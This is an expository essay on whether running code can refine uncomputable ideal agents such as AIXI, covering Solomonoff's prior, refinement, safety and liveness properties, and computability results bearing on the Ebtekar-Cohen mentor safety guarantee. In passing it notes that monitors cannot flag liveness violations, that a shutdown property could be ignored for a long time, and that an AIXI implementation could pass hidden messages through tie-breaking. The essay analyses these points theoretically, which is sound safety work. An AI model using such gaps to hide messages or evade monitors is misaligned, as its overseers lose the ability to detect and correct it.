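# What it would mean for running code to refine an uncomputable ideal agent

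## Ideal agents, programs and refinement

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a decision-maker that exists only as a mathematical definition, which specifies its choices whether or not any computer could calculate them. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Researchers study such agents because their definitions are exact enough for proofs, several of which concern safety. No program computes these agents, so any agent that people build and run must differ from them. In computer science, refinement is the relation between an abstract description and a working program that meets it. It is unclear whether running code can refine an uncomputable ideal and, if so, which of the ideal's proven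 properties the code would have.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (April 2026) prove a safety guarantee for an agent that is not computable, which is the first limitation they list. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses include worlds where the reward falls to −L, for some large number L. Once it has learnt to expect high rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from anything unprecedented. Whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over, meaning a trusted policy, human or machine. The guarantee covers any event E that a program can detect in the record of what has happened. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and L is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$ for a fixed constant C, the agent never triggers E until one of the mentors has done so. If E describes a catastrophe that no mentor would cause,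 the agent will not cause it either.

Suppose a company trains a neural network to predict what follows each action, adds a search over actions and a switch that hands control to a human, and releases the result as an approximation of this agent. Ebtekar and Cohen think this approach may be feasible, but they proved their "never" guarantee only for the ideal agent. Whether the guarantee also holds for the product depends on what "approximation" means, which requires some definitions.

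### Histories, policies, environments and programs

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a warehouse robot, the action might be a motor command, the observation a camera image, and the reward a point for each parcel delivered.

A *history* is the finite record of actions taken and percepts received so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, at every history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept after every history and action. Multiplying the policy's and the environment's probabilities cycle by cycle gives the probability of any longer history. A policy covers every possible history, most of which never occur, so two policies can match on every history a tester has seen and differ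 on others.

A *program* is a finite string of bits that a fixed machine executes. A function is *computable* if one program halts with the right output on every input. If the output is a real number, such as a probability, the program must compute it to any requested accuracy. Not every program halts on every input, and no general procedure can determine which ones do. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

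### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI's predictions rest on work that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The idea is to predict a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write Solomonoff's prior M for a string of data x as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here U is a universal machine (one that can run any program), p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. The machine writes its output one symbol at a time and never erases. The sum excludes strings that only add unread bits to a program already counted. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin flips supply the program.

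A toy machine with only three programs shows the arithmetic.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 01010101… |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 00000000… |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 01011111… |

The data 0101 rule out program B, because its output does not begin with those symbols. Programs A and C remain, so M(0101) = 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. A outputs 0 next and C outputs 1, so M(01010) = 4/16 and M(01011) = 1/16. Dividing each by 5/16 gives a prediction of 0 with probability 4/5 and 1 with probability 1/5. If the next symbol is 1, it rules out A, and C then has all the weight.

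Suppose we add a fourth program, D, of 3 bits, which prints 0101 and then runs forever without printing anything more. Its weight of 1/8 counts towards M(0101) but towards neither continuation, so the two predictions fall to 4/7 and 1/7 and no longer sum to one. M is uncomputable because there is no general way to find out whether a program like D has stalled or is just slow. A computer can run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far. The total climbs towards M(x), but we can't tell how close it is. A quantity that can be approximated from below in this way is called *lower semicomputable*.

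The same prior can also be written as a *Bayesian mixture*, a weighted average of many data sources, with weights that change as data arrive. The mixture contains every lower semicomputable source, and the *prior weight* of each, its share before any data, is about $2^{-K}$. Prediction with this mixture is called Solomonoff induction, and it is an attractive ideal because it learns quickly. Leike and Hutter report that if the data come from a computable source, and a forecaster who knows that source makes E errors, then Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

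The choice of machine can change the prediction. On a machine that gave C the 2-bit code and A the 4-bit code, the prediction after 0101 would flip, giving the symbol 1 probability 4/5. Universal machines can simulate one another, so program lengths on any two of them differ by at most a constant, but for a given piece of data that constant can outweigh everything else. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that for any computable predictor, one can pick a universal machine and finite limits on the computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. A claim to approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore empty unless whoever makes it names the machine and states the size of the error.

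### AIXI

Solomonoff induction only predicts. AIXI adds choice. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The current cycle is k and the last cycle of the agent's life is m. The symbols a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. Each q is a program that acts as an environment by reading the agent's actions and printing percepts. Its length in bits is ℓ(q).

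The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every environment program that would have produced exactly these percepts in response to these actions, and weights each by its length, as in Solomonoff's prior. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the end to the present, at each step averaging over what the environment might do and then picking the best action, a pattern programmers call *expectimax*. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

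On the last cycle, AIXI's choice needs no recursion. Suppose that two environment programs still fit the history, one of 2 bits and one of 4 bits. Going left earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while going right earns 0.5 in either. Left scores 1 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/16 = 0.25 and right scores 0.5 × 5/16, or about 0.16, so AIXI goes left. If the 0 is changed to −10, in the manner of Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, left scores 0.25 − 10/16 = −0.375 and the agent goes right. A program that saved time by skipping the 4-bit hypothesis would go left in both cases. By ignoring only a fifth of the remaining weight, it would take the risky action that the agent avoids in the second case.

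As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Meulemans, Nasser, Wolczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call AIXI a theoretical gold standard for single agents.

The best-known program named after AIXI at the time of Hutter's survey was MC-AIXI-CTW, which combines a Bayesian data-compression method with a sampled version of the expectimax search. It learnt noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter calls the program an approximation, yet in his abstract he says that AIXI itself learnt these games. This slip is harmless in a survey, but in a safety claim it would mean applying a theorem about AIXI to a program the theorem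 doesn't cover.

AIXI's definition also leaves ties between actions unresolved. Leike and Hutter note that when two actions share the highest score, the choice between them can be arbitrary. Strictly, "AIXI" therefore names a family of policies that each take a top-scoring action at every history.

Another kind of ideal agent, the infra-Bayesian agent, uses sets of possible environments as hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value over such a set. This rule is related to what economists call max-min expected utility. It supports guarantees that expected reward will not fall below a stated level, whichever environment in the set is the true one.

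### Specifications and refinement

In software engineering, a *specification* states precisely which behaviours a system may show, and it can leave choices open. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) treats a specification as a set of permitted behaviours, each a sequence of states. One description implements, or *refines*, another if every externally visible behaviour of the first is also a permitted behaviour of the second.

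A specification for a sorting routine might require it to return the input records in order of age. If the input is Ann, 30; Bo, 25; Cy, 30, two outputs meet the specification: Bo, Ann, Cy and Bo, Cy, Ann. One program may always keep tied records in their original order, another may reverse them, and a third may choose between the two orders at random. All three refine the specification, but a program that loses Cy's record does not.

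"Bo comes first" is true of both permitted outputs, so it is true of every program that refines the specification, including programs nobody has written yet. "Ann comes before Cy" is true of only one permitted output, so only some refinements have that property.

The general rule follows from the definition of a property in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions lie in that set. If the program's executions all lie within the specification, and the specification lies within the property, then the program's executions lie within the property. This proof applies to every property of single executions, however complicated the program.

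Abadi and Lamport's definition considers only visible behavior. In their example, two clocks display hours and minutes. One counts hidden seconds singly and the other in tens, but each implements the other because an observer sees the same display. For an agent, the visible part is the history of actions and percepts. A neural network with no list of hypotheses inside it could therefore in principle refine AIXI, if it always took a top-scoring action. Even a program with a mixture and an expectimax search inside it would not refine AIXI if it took other actions.

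Refinement can also be proved for large programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves it for an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C. The abstract specification requires only that the scheduler pick some runnable thread or the idle thread. A second, executable specification narrows this to a priority-based rotation, which the C code implements. The paper proves that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. To prove refinement between two layers, the prover exhibits, for each step the concrete system can take, a permitted abstract step that leaves both systems in corresponding states. The paper states its unproved assumptions, including that the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct.

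The method does not require the top layer to be executable. seL4's abstract specification describes the set of runnable threads by a logical condition, without an algorithm for finding them. A specification may even mention an uncomputable quantity, as in "given x, output a number no smaller than K(x)". No program computes K, but every x has a program that quotes it in full, and that program's length is at most about twice the length of x plus a constant. A routine that outputs this upper bound refines the specification. No program can refine the specification "output K(x)". A specification can be refined by a program exactly when some program's behaviour lies inside the set it permits.

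The inheritance rule can fail for requirements on a whole set of runs taken together. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a study of secure compilation, uses the established name *hyperproperties* for these. Suppose that a system holds a secret bit and its specification allows it to print 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Under the specification, an observer learns nothing about the secret from the printout. A program that always prints the secret produces only permitted runs, so it refines the specification even though it reveals the secret. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) cites secrecy requirements of this type as the standard case in which refinement fails to preserve a property. An implementation of AIXI could similarly pass messages through the way it breaks ties.

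Expected values raise a related problem, since an average over many histories is not a property of any one of them. Treating the whole policy as the behaviour solves this. The specification is then a set of policies, and a program refines it if the program's policy is in the set. For AIXI, the set contains every policy that takes a top-scoring action after every history.

### Safety and liveness properties

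Alpern and Schneider divide properties of single executions into two basic kinds. A *safety property* is a requirement that can only be violated at some finite point, after which the violation cannot be undone. For example, "the robot never opens the outer door before an operator has opened it" is a safety property, because if the robot breaks this rule, it does so at a specific cycle, and nothing it does later can change that.

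A *liveness property* is a requirement that can still be met after any finite history. For example, "the robot eventually returns to its dock" is a liveness property because the robot may still return however long it has been away, so no finite history refutes the claim. With a deadline, as in "the robot returns within 100 cycles", it becomes a safety property, because any violation is evident at cycle 100.

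Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "The robot stays inside until an operator opens the door, and an operator eventually does", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of executions whose every finite beginning can be continued into an execution in P, and let L consist of P together with every execution outside S. The executions in both S and L are exactly those in P. S is a safety property. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into an execution in L. If a beginning can be continued into P, that continuation is in L. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L.

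The distinction between safety and liveness affects what someone testing or monitoring an agent can detect. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, model properties as automata that read an execution one state at a time. If the execution violates a safety property, the automaton gets stuck at the step where the violation occurs, so a monitor can in principle raise an alarm there. A liveness violation does not occur at any particular step, so a monitor has no step at which to raise one.

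"Safety" is a technical term here, and whether a property counts as a safety property does not depend on harm. "The robot never returns to its dock" is also a safety property. "The agent eventually shuts down after a shutdown request" is a liveness property, although most people would call it a safety property. An agent could ignore the request for a year without violating that property.

Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee is a safety property in the technical sense, provided that the history records whether the agent or a mentor chose each action. If the agent triggers E first, it does so at a particular cycle, and the guarantee is false from then on. They also prove that the agent eventually matches or outdoes every mentor almost all of the time, which has the form of a liveness property. A program that deviates from the ideal agent for a thousand cycles and then follows it forever could still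 satisfy this second claim, but a single wrong action during those thousand cycles can violate the first.

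## Exact refinement and why no program achieves it

A "never" guarantee such as Ebtekar and Cohen's can fail at a single history, so the surest way for a program to inherit it is to take a permitted action at every history. Such a program would refine the ideal exactly. But AIXI's definition gives no method for computing the permitted actions, and software engineers have disagreed about whether a description without such a method can serve as a specification.

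### The dispute over executable specifications

In *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989), Hayes and Jones argued that a specification should state the properties a program must have, even if no machine can run the statement. They thought that requiring specifications to be executable would limit what a specification language can express, and could also tempt programmers to copy the specification's algorithm or fix one result where several would be acceptable. Fuchs replied in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (1992) that incorrect software was a worse problem than inexpressive languages, and that users find mistakes earlier if they can run the specification. He translated Hayes and Jones's examples into a logic programming language, often by having the computer generate candidates and test each one.

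One example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which Hayes and Jones define as a common divisor that no other common divisor exceeds. A program that searched by this definition alone would never finish, because there is always a larger number to try. Fuchs makes the definition executable by adding the bound that no divisor of a number is larger than the number itself. For 12 and 18, the program only has to try 1 to 12 to find 6. Adding the bound doesn't change the result, because it rules out only numbers that can't be common divisors.

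Another example is the infinite sequence of numbers whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Fuchs again adds a bound, and his program lists the members up to 20. This time the bound changes the task, because the program returns only a finite part of what the specification describes. Hayes and Jones also wanted a specification language to be able to state the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Fuchs mentions that example but gives no executable version, and none exists.

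A programmer could treat AIXI's formula the same way, running each hypothesis for a limited time and ignoring anything it would have printed later. This limit would be harmless only if, for any desired precision, one could compute how long to wait for the running total for Solomonoff's prior M to come that close to M. M would then be computable, which it is not, so any computable limit replaces AIXI with a different specification.

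Fuchs also held that a specification must be constructive, meaning that it must show how to find the thing it describes, and AIXI's formula does not do this. Advances since Hayes and Jones wrote may allow interpreters to run programs that contain declarative specifications, as *agile specifications* (2009) suggests, but no such advance can make an uncomputable function computable. AIXI can still be a specification in Abadi and Lamport's sense, which does not require a specification to be executable.

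### Consistent specifications that no program meets

A specification can be impossible to implement for two reasons. "Return a number greater than 5 and less than 3" is contradictory, so nothing meets it, computable or otherwise. Queen's University's *Unimplementable Specifications* gives an example with no contradiction. The function HALTS receives one file containing a function definition and another containing an argument. It must return true if the defined function terminates on that argument and false otherwise. Exactly one mathematical function meets this specification, but no program computes it.

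Suppose a program for HALTS existed. Someone could then write a program G that reads a program's text, uses HALTS to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, G would stop exactly when the program for HALTS outputs that G does not stop. That output would be wrong, so no program for HALTS exists.

AIXI's specification is also free of contradiction. For an agent with no fixed end to its life, it reads

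$$\pi(h)\in\arg\max_{a}V^*_\xi(ha)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

Here π is the policy, ξ is the universal mixture of environments, and V*(ha) is the highest expected reward the agent can obtain after taking action a at history h. Discount weights with a finite sum make later rewards count for less. Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1 and finite sets of actions and percepts. Under these conditions, some policy meets the specification.

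The conditions matter because an instruction to maximise something can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at cycle t, and 0 for never pressing it. Pressing one cycle later is always better, but never pressing gives 0, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI from rewards to utilities over whole histories, and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. The button's utility function is not continuous, because pressing at cycle one million and never pressing are identical for the first 999,999 cycles but differ in utility by almost 1.

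### The diagonal argument

For any computable predictor that assigns probabilities to the next bit, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly by always choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. For example, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, and we choose a 1 whenever it is 1/2 or less. The estimate then rises to 2/3, so we choose a 0. That returns it to 1/2, so we choose a 1 again. Continuing this way produces the simple pattern 101010…, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

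The same construction works against every computable predictor. A program that can calculate a probability to any requested accuracy may still be unable to determine whether that probability is exactly 1/2, but an estimate accurate to 0.01 is enough, because the chosen bit then has probability at most 0.51. After 100 bits, the predictor has assigned the true sequence a probability below $10^{-29}$.

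The sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and contradicting it. Solomonoff's mixture M therefore includes that program with some fixed prior weight w, so M gives every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least w. If w is one in a million, the predictor's probability falls below M's within 21 bits. So M differs from every computable predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this argument in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to show that M is not computable.

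A program might choose AIXI's actions without calculating M, so proving that no program can do so takes a separate argument. Leike and Hutter suppose that a program P always takes an AIXI-optimal action. They define an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what P would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first acts differently from P. Because P is a program, this environment is computable and has some prior weight w in AIXI's mixture.

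When P acts in that environment, its reward is always 0. The mixture learns to predict the results of the agent's own actions, so the expected value of continuing to follow P falls towards 0 and at some cycle drops below w. The environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight in the mixture is still at least w, and in that environment any departure from P gives a reward of 1 forever. Departing is therefore worth at least w, so P's action at that cycle is not optimal.

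The proof works for every universal machine and every way of breaking ties, so no program chooses a top-scoring action at every history, even though the specification permits any such action. If a program took forbidden actions at only finitely many histories, a finite list of corrections would turn it into an exact implementation, which is impossible. Every program therefore departs from AIXI at infinitely many histories, though it may never encounter most of them.

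### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable questions are further from being computable than others, and the *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks them by how many alternating uses of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. A question is labelled Σ if its statement starts with "there is" and Π if it starts with "for every", with a number that counts the alternating phrases. Whether a program halts is a Σ₁ question, because the program halts if there is a step at which it stops. Whether it halts on every input is a Π₂ question, because for every input there must be such a step. A question is labelled Δ if it can be stated in both the Σ and Π forms with the same number.

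| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁, computable | Halt with the right answer | Does program A halt within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | Confirm every "yes" but not every "no" | Does A ever halt? |
| Δ₂, limit computable | Change its answer finitely often and settle on the right one | Does A halt while B runs forever? |
| Π₂ | In general, not even settle on the right answer | Does A halt on every input? |
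| Δ₃ | Settle on the right answer if it can consult a halting oracle | Does A halt on every input while B does not? |

In the Δ₂ example, a program can start with "no", switch to "yes" if A halts, and switch back to "no" if B halts. Its last answer is right, but an observer can't be sure which answer is the last. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that answers every halting question correctly. For functions with numerical values, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit computability as approximation "to arbitrary but unknown precision".

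M itself is lower semicomputable, but prediction needs the ratio of two such quantities, M(x followed by the next symbol) / M(x), and estimates of a ratio can rise or fall as the computation runs. In the toy machine introduced earlier, suppose the data are 0101 and only program A has printed enough symbols to count so far. The estimated probability that the next symbol is 1 is then 0. It rises to 1/5 when program C prints 01011, then falls to 1/7 when program D prints 0101 and stalls. Leike and Hutter prove that these conditional probabilities are limit computable, but that no program can approach them from one side only.

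Discarding every program that stalls, which D also suggests, makes the problem harder. A program never stalls if, for every length, there is a step by which it has printed that much, and deciding this is a Π₂ question. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which the prior without stalling programs is not limit computable. Rescaling M's predictions to sum to one is safer because it keeps them limit computable.

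Any semicomputable policy is also computable. Suppose a program could confirm the policy's action at each history but could never reject a wrong one. There are finitely many actions and the policy chooses one of them, so testing them all in parallel would always end in a confirmation. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be lower semicomputable, even though the universal mixture is, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes.

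### What the classifications prove about AIXI

Leike and Hutter write in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, and they repeat this in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018). Their tables support a narrower claim, because they distinguish AIXI from optimal agents in general and also distinguish two definitions of expected value. The *iterative* definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever, while the *recursive* definition counts every reward the agent receives. The results for agents with discounted rewards are as follows.

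| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃, and Σ₁-hard on a chosen machine | Limit computable, and Σ₁-hard on a chosen machine |
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ₄, and Π₂-hard on a chosen machine | Δ₃, and Π₂-hard on a chosen machine |
| Optimal agent for a semicomputable environment, recursive value | Δ₃, and Π₂-hard for a chosen environment | Limit computable, and Σ₁-hard for a chosen environment |

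A policy is Π₂-hard if anyone who had it could use it to answer every Π₂ question, so a Π₂-hard policy cannot be limit computable. A Σ₁-hard policy may still be, since the halting problem is itself limit computable. The results in the tables therefore rule out limit computability for iterative AIXI with discounting, on a machine that Leike and Hutter designed for the purpose, but not for exact AIXI with the recursive value function. The Π₂ result nearest to that case concerns an optimal agent in a specially built environment, which is different from AIXI's mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis that includes these results, has the same gap between its text and its table.

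The papers show that no program computes AIXI with the recursive value function, but that a machine with a halting oracle could approach it in the limit and an ordinary program can approach an epsilon-optimal version.

### Ties that no program can detect

One cause of the difficulty is that two actions can have exactly the same value. If their values differ, good enough approximations eventually show which is larger. If they are equal, the approximations may keep switching order forever, in which case a program that picks the action with the higher current estimate never settles on one. If there were no ties at any history, exact recursive AIXI would be limit computable.

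A version of Leike and Hutter's hardness proof for optimal agents with finite lifetimes shows how hard it can be to detect a tie between two actions. It uses an arbitrary program n and infinitely many possible worlds, numbered from 0, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action α pays 1 in world i if program n halts on input i, and nothing otherwise. Action β pays 1 in every world. If the program halts on every input, both actions are worth 1. If it fails to halt only on input 9, α is worth 1 − 1/1024, or about 0.999. An agent that prefers α in a tie will take α exactly when program n halts on every input, so computing its choice requires answering a Π₂ question.

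The uncomputability here comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties. β is always worth 1, and α is never worth more, so a program that always takes β is optimal for every n and needs no computation. The policy that breaks ties in favor of α is not even limit computable, yet the program that always takes β trivially refines the specification "take any top-scoring action". This is a practical reason to treat an ideal agent as a set of permitted policies rather than one policy with an arbitrary rule for ties.

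That freedom does not always help. A designer can seldom know in advance that one action is always at least as good as the rest, and the adversarial environment above shows that AIXI's specification has no computable refinement under any tie rule. The tables do not settle whether some tie rule makes exact recursive AIXI limit computable on every machine.

Epsilon-optimality removes the problem of ties. A program keeps its current action until another action's estimated value is higher by more than a set tolerance. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often, and the action it settles on is nearly optimal, though it may still be unsafe. The tolerance has to be smaller than epsilon because small losses at successive cycles add up. Leike and Hutter note that epsilon can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

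Allowing a small error does not make AIXI computable either. Leike and Hutter build a machine whose mixture gives half its weight to an environment where the better action depends on whether a program halts. When the agent observes a run of ones followed by a zero, the length of the run identifies the program. Action α then gives a reward of 1/2 in each later cycle. Action β gives a reward of 1 if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The rest of the mixture has a weight of 1/8, so it can shift the comparison by at most 1/8. If the program halts, β's value is higher by at least 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. If it does not, α's value is higher by at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Any agent within 1/9 of optimal must therefore choose the better action, which requires solving the halting problem.

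### Conditioning on surviving forever

The other cause is the iterative value function, which Hutter used in his original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon. It fixes a final cycle, adds up the rewards in histories that reach that cycle, and then lets the final cycle go to infinity. If a hypothesis stops producing percepts, all the rewards the agent received under it drop out of the sum.

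Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a small reward, say 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative agent chooses the second action because it ignores the reward of 1, which belongs to a history that ends. It therefore fails to maximise expected reward, while the recursive agent chooses the first action.

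The iterative definition is also harder to approximate. Applying it requires knowing which hypotheses continue forever, which is again a Π₂ question. Under the recursive definition, a program can add each expected reward to a total as soon as it finds one. Because rewards are never negative, running the hypotheses for longer never lowers the total. The program also approximates the probability of the history so far from below, so dividing the total by that probability gives a limit-computable value.

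Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to interpret the missing probability. On the toy machine with program D, the predictions after 0101 are 4/7 for a 0 and 1/7 for a 1, which leaves 2/7 unassigned. If the missing probability is a chance of death, the sequence ends with probability 2/7. If it represents ignorance, the 2/7 could belong to either symbol, so the probability of a 1 lies anywhere from 1/7 to 3/7. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

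Under the ignorance reading, they calculate values with the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for imprecise probabilities. In this example, it gives the missing share to whichever symbol is worse for the agent, so a bet that pays 1 if the next symbol is 1 is worth 1/7. They prove that applying the integral to discounted rewards gives the recursive value function. The two readings agree there because the worst possible outcome is a reward of 0 forever, which is also what the agent receives after death. For more general utilities, the readings can differ, and the ignorance reading has slightly better computability.

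This changes when rewards can be negative, because an ending gives a reward of 0, which is better than a negative one. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of agents with negative rewards. Leike and Hutter's proof that a running total can only rise also fails if some rewards are negative, so it does not directly cover Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which has some hypotheses that include a reward of −L. Anyone who claims to implement "AIXI" has to specify which value function they mean, since the two definitions can require different actions at the same history.

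### Does a usable ideal have to be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. Limit-computable functions have an *anytime algorithm*, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer.

Limit computability is a reasonable condition for approximation. If an ideal policy is not limit computable, no program's successive answers settle on its actions at every history, however long the program runs. The claim that more computing power brings us closer to the ideal would then have no clear meaning for the policy as a whole.

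Limit computability, however, is neither necessary nor sufficient for refinement. A loose specification can permit a trivial program as well as policies that are not limit computable, as in the example where β always yields 1. The hierarchy level of one permitted policy therefore does not determine whether another is computable. Limit computability is also not sufficient, because HALTS is limit computable and no program implements it.

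An ideal can also be useful when no one intends to implement it. *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as an upper bound on an uncomputable measure of intelligence. Such a bound is less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a particular program will behave safely.

Leike and Hutter met their own demand by changing the ideal. They replaced the iterative value function with the recursive one and exact optimality with epsilon-optimality. They did something similar for BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's agent that alternates between seeking reward and seeking information. BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, and Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable. By using nearly optimal policies instead, and under a condition on the discounting, they obtain a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable stochastic environment. Each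 substitution produces a new specification, so theorems about the old ideal must be proved again for the new one.

### Finite lifetimes

The impossibility proof for a single policy relies on an agent that can live for any number of cycles. If the agent's lifetime is fixed in advance, it can encounter only finitely many histories, and its policy is a finite table with one action for each. Suppose the agent has two actions, two possible percepts and a life of two cycles. It chooses once at the start and once after each of the four possible first cycles, so the table has five entries and there are 2⁵ = 32 possible tables. Each table can be stored in a short program, so at least one of these 32 programs refines AIXI exactly.

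The same reasoning applies to any fixed lifetime, though the tables grow quickly. For three cycles, each table has 21 entries, and there are about two million possible tables. For 100 cycles, each table has about 5 × 10⁵⁹ entries, so nobody could store one in full, although a shorter program might produce the same actions.

The hard part is finding the right table. Leike and Hutter therefore treat AIXI with a finite lifetime as a function that takes the lifetime and returns an optimal policy, and they prove that no program computes this function. There may be a correct program for each lifetime, but there is no general method for finding it.

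If a formal system proves only true statements, there are infinitely many lifetimes for which it cannot prove any table optimal. Suppose there were only finitely many. A programmer could store optimal tables for those lifetimes in a program. For any other lifetime, the program could list the system's proofs until it found one showing that some table is optimal for that lifetime, and return that table. This would be a general method for finding optimal tables, and no such method exists.

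The machine that poses halting questions provides an example. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that lists every consequence of Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the program never halts. When the observations pick out this program, the optimal action is α. If Peano arithmetic could prove that α is optimal, it could also prove that the program never halts, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. A stronger theory could prove that α is optimal here, but if it is consistent, it could not prove which action is optimal for a program that searches for contradictions in that stronger theory.

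A table that happened to be correct would have every property that AIXI's specification guarantees for that lifetime, but its owner would have no grounds for relying on those properties. The assurance that seL4 offers comes from a proof that its code meets its specification, and for AIXI such a proof may not exist even when the correct code does.

Finite tables can also come close to AIXI's score over an endless life. The thesis proves that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI on a measure that averages reward over all environments in the mixture. A program can do this by storing AIXI's actions for the first cycles in a table, after which it can take any action, including ones that AIXI would never take. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, a table that covers ten cycles loses at most 1/1024 of the maximum possible score.

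## Approximation in the limit

No program computes AIXI, but Leike and Hutter's classifications show that a program's successive answers can converge on the actions of a nearly optimal version. Developers of learning systems sometimes make a similar claim, that their program approaches an ideal as it gets more computing power or data. A safety theorem about the ideal helps only if it implies something about the running program with the computing power and data it has now.

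### Convergence with computation and with experience

*Convergence with computation* means that a program's answer, given a fixed history h and s computing steps, tends to the ideal answer for h as s grows. *Convergence with experience* means that a fixed agent's behaviour after a history of t cycles tends to some standard, such as the ideal agent's behaviour or the true probabilities, as t grows.

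Convergence with computation and convergence with experience do not imply each other. Suppose an ideal robot controller never opens the outer door, and a controller with a budget of s steps keeps it shut for s cycles and opens it at every later cycle. After a history of 500 cycles, every budget above 500 gives the ideal action, and any other history has a similar threshold, so the controllers converge with computation. But no controller with a fixed budget converges with experience, because it opens the door at every cycle after s. Another controller might open the door once, at cycle 5, and behave ideally from then on. It converges with experience, but if its program ignores the budget, extra computation will never correct the action at cycle 5.

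Solomonoff induction converges with experience. If a computable source μ generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of Solomonoff's prior M tend to the true probabilities. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, measure the error at step t by the Hellinger distance

$$h_t=\sum_a\left(\sqrt{M(a\mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}\right)^2$$

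where a runs over the possible next symbols and $x_{<t}$ is the data so far. If w is the prior weight of μ in M, the expected sum of these errors over all time is at most ln(1/w). The expected number of steps with an error of ε or more is therefore at most ln(1/w)/ε. For a source with a weight of $2^{-100}$, ln(1/w) is about 69. Predicting 50:50 when the true probabilities are 90:10 is an error of about 0.21, so M makes errors that large at most about 330 times on average.

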